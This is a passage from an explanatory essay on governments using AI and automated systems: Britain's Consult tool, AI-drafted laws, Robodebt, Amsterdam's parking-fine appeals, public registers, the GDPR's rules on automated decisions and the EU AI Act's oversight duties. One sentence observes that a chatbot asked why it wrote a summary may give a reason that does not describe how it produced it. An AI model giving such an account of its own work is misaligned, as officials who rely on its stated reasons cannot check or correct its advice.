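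Civil servants use similar tools on a larger scale. Britain's government built Consult, which sorts replies to public consultations into themes. In its first live use, in 2025, it analysed more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Officials checked the themes. The government reported that the results nearly matched those of human analysts, and estimated that such tools could save officials 75,000 days of work a year. Ministers still decide the policy, but many will read only the summary of the replies.

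Officials also use AI to draft laws. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance about stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously before he revealed that ChatGPT had written it. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. The officials who issue a rule remain legally responsible for it, but they can defend it properly only if they understand the reasons for its provisions.

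### Arguments for and against

The best argument for using AI to advise government is that the alternative is often poor. A local councillor with no research staff can use AI to find out in minutes how other cities have handled a problem. Without it, officials who receive 50,000 replies to a consultation may read only a sample or hire a contractor.

Software can also treat like cases alike, which people often fail to do. In a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants while another in the same building granted it to 88%. A consistent program would remove such differences, but it would also repeat any error it contained, as Robodebt did across hundreds of thousands of cases. Consistency can also make an error harder to notice, because there are no conflicting decisions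 to suggest that one may be wrong.

Advice also contains value judgements that its reader may not notice. Suppose that in a consultation on a new online booking system, 1,900 people say they like it and 12 disabled people say they cannot use it. A summary that ranks themes by frequency may leave out the 12, although their objection is the one that should change the policy. Human analysts make such judgements too, and a minister can ask them why. A chatbot will also give a reason if asked, but that reason may not describe how it produced the summary.

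A ministry that depends on one supplier's model may get different advice on the same question without knowing why, because the company can change the model overnight. The company may also have an interest in the policy, for example if a minister consults its chatbot about liability for AI. Using models from competing suppliers would help, although they may share errors because they were trained on much of the same text.

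Voters cannot remove a chatbot or a civil servant, but they can remove the minister who took the advice. Being unable to remove the adviser is therefore a weaker objection to chatbots than it sounds. It matters more that an inquiry can question a human adviser under oath. The Robodebt investigators asked officials what they had known and why they had kept quiet, and no chatbot could have given that evidence.

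Records can partly make up for this. In 2025 *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked, among other things, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. If governments kept such records routinely, parliaments could see what a minister had asked and whether anyone had checked the answer.

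Governments need to check advice even when it comes from a reputable firm. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte refunded part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government on automated welfare penalties. The firm had used a language model, and the report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from the court case that had helped to end Robodebt. The department that paid for the report missed the errors, and an academic found them after publication.

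### Reasons, appeals and registers

A statement of reasons is the simplest protection for a citizen. Robodebt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. If the student in the example had read "we divided your annual earnings by 26", she could have spotted the mistake at once.

An explanation of a decision does not always justify it. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) draws on a distinction between explaining how a system reached a result and justifying the result by an outside standard. "Your score was high because you are not Dutch" would have accurately explained some Dutch cases, but it would not have justified the scores. A learned model's result is harder even to explain, because it may depend on hundreds of factors that no official can weigh.

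Appeals give the citizen a way to challenge the justification. In Amsterdam's system for parking fines, cars with cameras scan number plates and check them against a national register. If a driver has not paid within five minutes, a human reviewer looks at four photographs to see whether the car was, for instance, unloading or waiting at a traffic light. If the reviewer is unsure, they send somebody to look. The reviewer has evidence of their own and the power to act on it, both of which the Dutch benefits officials lacked when they received only a score. The driver can see the photographs online and has six weeks to appeal. Parking is a much easier case, though, because a photograph can settle most disputes.

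An appeal corrects only the case of the person who brings it. If a rule produces 100,000 wrong debts and 2% of the recipients appeal successfully, 98,000 wrong debts remain. The people who do not appeal are often those with the least time, money or confidence. The agency must therefore look for the same error in other cases when it loses an appeal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing significant tribunal decisions and setting up a system to bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that departments tell people in plain language when they automate decisions and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms, and that a separate body audit automated decisions.

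Public registers help outsiders find systems to examine. Amsterdam has one, and Britain made registration compulsory for central government departments in 2024. That November, *The Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a system since the requirement began, although the government published more records soon afterwards. Register entries also need to be specific to be useful. "The tool supports officials in assessing claims" would have accurately described the Dutch model without telling parents that it used nationality. Alfrink and colleagues interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants, whose answers suggest that the people who take part in consultations may not represent those a system affects, and that cities need more staff who can develop and run AI responsibly.

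### European law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for agencies to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an official click "approve". The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, which argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank's choice drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a risk score that automatically suspends a benefit should count as a decision, even if an official examines the family later. The ruling is harder to apply when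 an official usually agrees with a score, because somebody has to prove how much the score influenced her.

In February 2025 the court also ruled, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data to reach a result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

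The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes many public uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that help to decide who receives essential benefits or who must repay them. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Agencies must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. People can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision about them.

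These duties address an official's knowledge and authority more directly than the time she has. The Act does not set a maximum caseload, so an agency could train an official, give her the power to reject scores and still leave her 12 minutes for each case. A regulator could test whether her oversight works by secretly inserting wrong scores and counting how many she catches.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, unless a significant redesign makes the duties apply sooner. Bans on a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

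The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. It defines an AI system by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes programs that only follow rules written entirely by people. Dividing a year's earnings by 26 is such a rule. Neither the GDPR nor the royal commission's recommendations have this limit. The recommendations apply to automated decisions whether or not the software uses machine learning.
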